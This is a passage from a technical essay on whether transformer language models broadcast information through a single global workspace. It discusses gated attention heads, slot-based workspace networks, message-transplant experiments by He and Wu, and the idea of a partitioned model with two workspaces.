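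Peng and colleagues interpret the first pair as redundant, since either stream can replace much of the other. Each stream could instead supply half of a joint signal. For small changes, their measure of damage grows with the square of the change, so restoring half of the signal would undo 75% of the damage. Under either explanation, the two streams contribute largely to the same thing, which is evidence against a separate broadcast per stream. This evidence comes from a single model.

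*Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) gives different streams different training objectives. This should make the streams more likely to specialise, although every layer can still read a blend of all of them.

This is at best weak support for the single-broadcast view. A dominant stream works much like an ordinary residual stream and can contain just as many subspaces and private channels. Counting streams only counts carriers, which is the weakest way to count broadcasts (see Section 3).

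### A gate for each head

Cirrincione proposes a different change, a position-gated output projection, as a partial remedy for the non-identifiability problem in Section 2. It multiplies each head's contribution by a gate between 0 and 1 before adding it to the stream:

x′ = x + g₁O₁r₁ + g₂O₂r₂ + … + g₁₂O₁₂r₁₂

The model calculates each gate from the current stream x and a vector p that encodes the token's position:

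gₕ = σ(wₕ·x + uₕ·p + bₕ)

Here wₕ, uₕ and bₕ are learned, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In BERT-base, each head adds 768 + 768 + 1 = 1,537 parameters, for a total of 18,444 per layer, or 3.1% of the output projection's 589,824. Cirrincione gives a figure of less than 1.6%, but that would be correct only if the position weights were left out.

The gates don't preserve the source of a message, because they change how strongly the heads write but not the directions in which they write. In Section 2's example of two heads that share a direction, a gate of 1 on head 1 and 0.5 on head 2 would change the total from (3, 5, 2, 0) to (3, 3, 1, 0), and the second coordinate would still be as ambiguous.

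Gates on attention heads are more relevant to selection. A gate near 0 can keep a head's message out of the stream for one token and not another, which an ordinary output projection can't do. But each gate has its own value, so admitting one head doesn't exclude the rest, and the heads still don't compete for entry.

Cirrincione predicts that in a BERT-base model with gates, the more directional heads will have gates that vary more with position, with a correlation above 0.6 in every layer. A head is directional if the score token A gives to token B can differ greatly from the score B gives to A. Cirrincione has not tested this prediction. Even if it is correct, it would show how the model uses its gates but not whether later components can tell the heads apart.

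### A workspace that modules compete to enter

In 2021, Goyal and colleagues built a network around a shared workspace with a small number of memory slots. Its modules compete to write to the slots, and all of them can then read the contents. This gives the network the limited capacity and competition that an ordinary residual stream lacks. But a workspace with more than one slot can hold several contents at once, so even a purpose-built workspace may make several broadcasts at the same time.

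In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) asked whether the modules in such networks use what they receive. Most of their experiments use AFGW, a small language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module has facts about who holds each object, another has facts about where each person is, and the other two have no facts. Modules can exchange information only through the workspace.

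AFGW takes four rounds to produce each token. In every round, each module writes a packet pₑ, and all the modules then receive the same broadcast:

b = π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + π₃p₃ + π₄p₄

AFGW computes its weights with a softmax over the four packets and an empty option, so a larger weight for one packet leaves less for the others. This built-in workspace has competition and global broadcast but still adds its messages together, so a summed vector is compatible with a workspace. AFGW differs from a transformer layer mainly because the modules that write to its workspace compete with each other and receive the resulting broadcast.

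### Transplanting a message

Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. To answer "Where is the football?", the module that holds the locations needs to get from the workspace the fact that Jeff has it. A correct answer doesn't show which module computed it. The sending module may have sent "Jeff", leaving the other to look up his location, or its message may already have contained the answer.

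He and Wu distinguish these cases by replacing the message with one from another story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. There are three likely answers:

- "Room" if the receiver ignores the new message.
- "Kitchen" if the receiver relays an answer contained in the message.
- "Hospital" if the receiver learns that Bill has the football and looks up Bill's location in its own memory.

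He and Wu call the last of these the hybrid answer. The results depended on how they trained the model and which facts each module could read.

| Model | Result of the transplant | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| Four main AFGW models | Hybrid answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases | Combines the message with its own knowledge |
| Variant whose training data let only the sender find the answer | The other story's answer in 511 of 512 cases | Relays the message |
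| The same variant with ordinary training data | Hybrid answer in all 512 cases | Combines the message with its own knowledge |
| Workspace model in which one module reads all the facts | No change in any of 2,048 cases | Ignores the message |

In the last model, one module could solve the whole problem, so the broadcast was almost unnecessary. A built-in workspace therefore doesn't guarantee that anything uses the broadcast. The second and third models have the same architecture, and both fail when the workspace is turned off, but only one of them combines the information it receives with information it already has.

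He and Wu also found that the message in their main models works by changing what the receiver looks up. When they kept the transplanted message but restored the receiver's original memory queries, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Wang's results in Section 4 suggest a similar pattern among GPT-2's heads.

In one variant, He and Wu fixed all the packet weights at one fifth, so the modules no longer competed for the workspace. Receivers still combined the sender's message with their own knowledge, so they could evidently extract the message from an evenly weighted sum. This is easier than separating messages in a crowded residual stream, though, because AFGW adds only four packets. A second variant replaced the broadcast with point-to-point messages between modules and passed the same tests. A hybrid answer, which combines the message with the receiver's own knowledge,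 is therefore evidence that the receiver uses a message, but not that the message is a broadcast.

To test for broadcast, He and Wu built a version in which one sender serves three receivers, which hold people's locations, colours and access rights. After a single transplant, all three gave their own hybrid answers in 84% of 1,024 cases, compared with 3% without the transplant. Three receivers is a small number, but this is the kind of evidence sought in Section 3, because one message changes what several components do and each uses it differently.

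Experiments that remove heads or directions, such as those in Section 4, may miss channels that have a backup. In another experiment, He and Wu added a second route between the two modules that have facts and trained two models to work with either route. With the workspace switched off, these models lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512, but transplanting a message changed 76 and 134 outputs to the hybrid answer. A channel can therefore be in use even if the model barely needs it.

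### The same test in a pretrained transformer

He and Wu ran part of the protocol on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer. The model first generated a name and later had to look up that name's code in a table. Transplanting the representation of a different name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. In 70 of the 72 cases where the answer changed, restoring the original attention weights undid the change and installing the new weights alone reproduced it, so the effect depended on where the model attended in the table.

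So a transformer without a built-in workspace can also combine a message with information from elsewhere, although the transplant produced the hybrid answer in only 55% of cases. He and Wu chose a place where they already knew one part of the text had to use another, and they did not test whether the name reached several receivers. The result is equally consistent with a broadcast and with a private message to a few lookup heads. Running the three-receiver test on a pretrained model would be more informative for our question.

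### Could one model have two workspaces?

Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude has no hemispheres, and wonder whether a suitably partitioned model could host two J-spaces that sometimes disagree. They compare such a model to split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain.

They don't say how to partition the model, but the designs above suggest some requirements. Hyper-connections alone would not be enough, because every layer can read from all the streams. Each half would need its own stream and its own heads and MLPs, which would read from and write to only that stream, even when a head copies content from another position. The two halves might share only the input text and the final unembedding.

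Researchers could then compute a separate J-lens for each half and compare the resulting words. Huang and Wang did something similar for models that process images and text, with one lens for the vision encoder and another for the language decoder, both using the decoder's vocabulary. But the encoder passes its output to the decoder, so the two work in sequence, unlike two hemispheres, which work side by side.

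The ambiguous sentences from Section 6 would be a natural way to test for two workspaces. If the input were an even mixture of France and China, one half might settle on France and the other on China. That would be good evidence of two workspaces if many components in each half used that half's answer. It would still differ from parallel broadcast in an ordinary transformer, which requires several contents to be available to the same components at once. If the halves agreed, the result would be weak evidence either way, because both read the same text and could reach the same answer independently.
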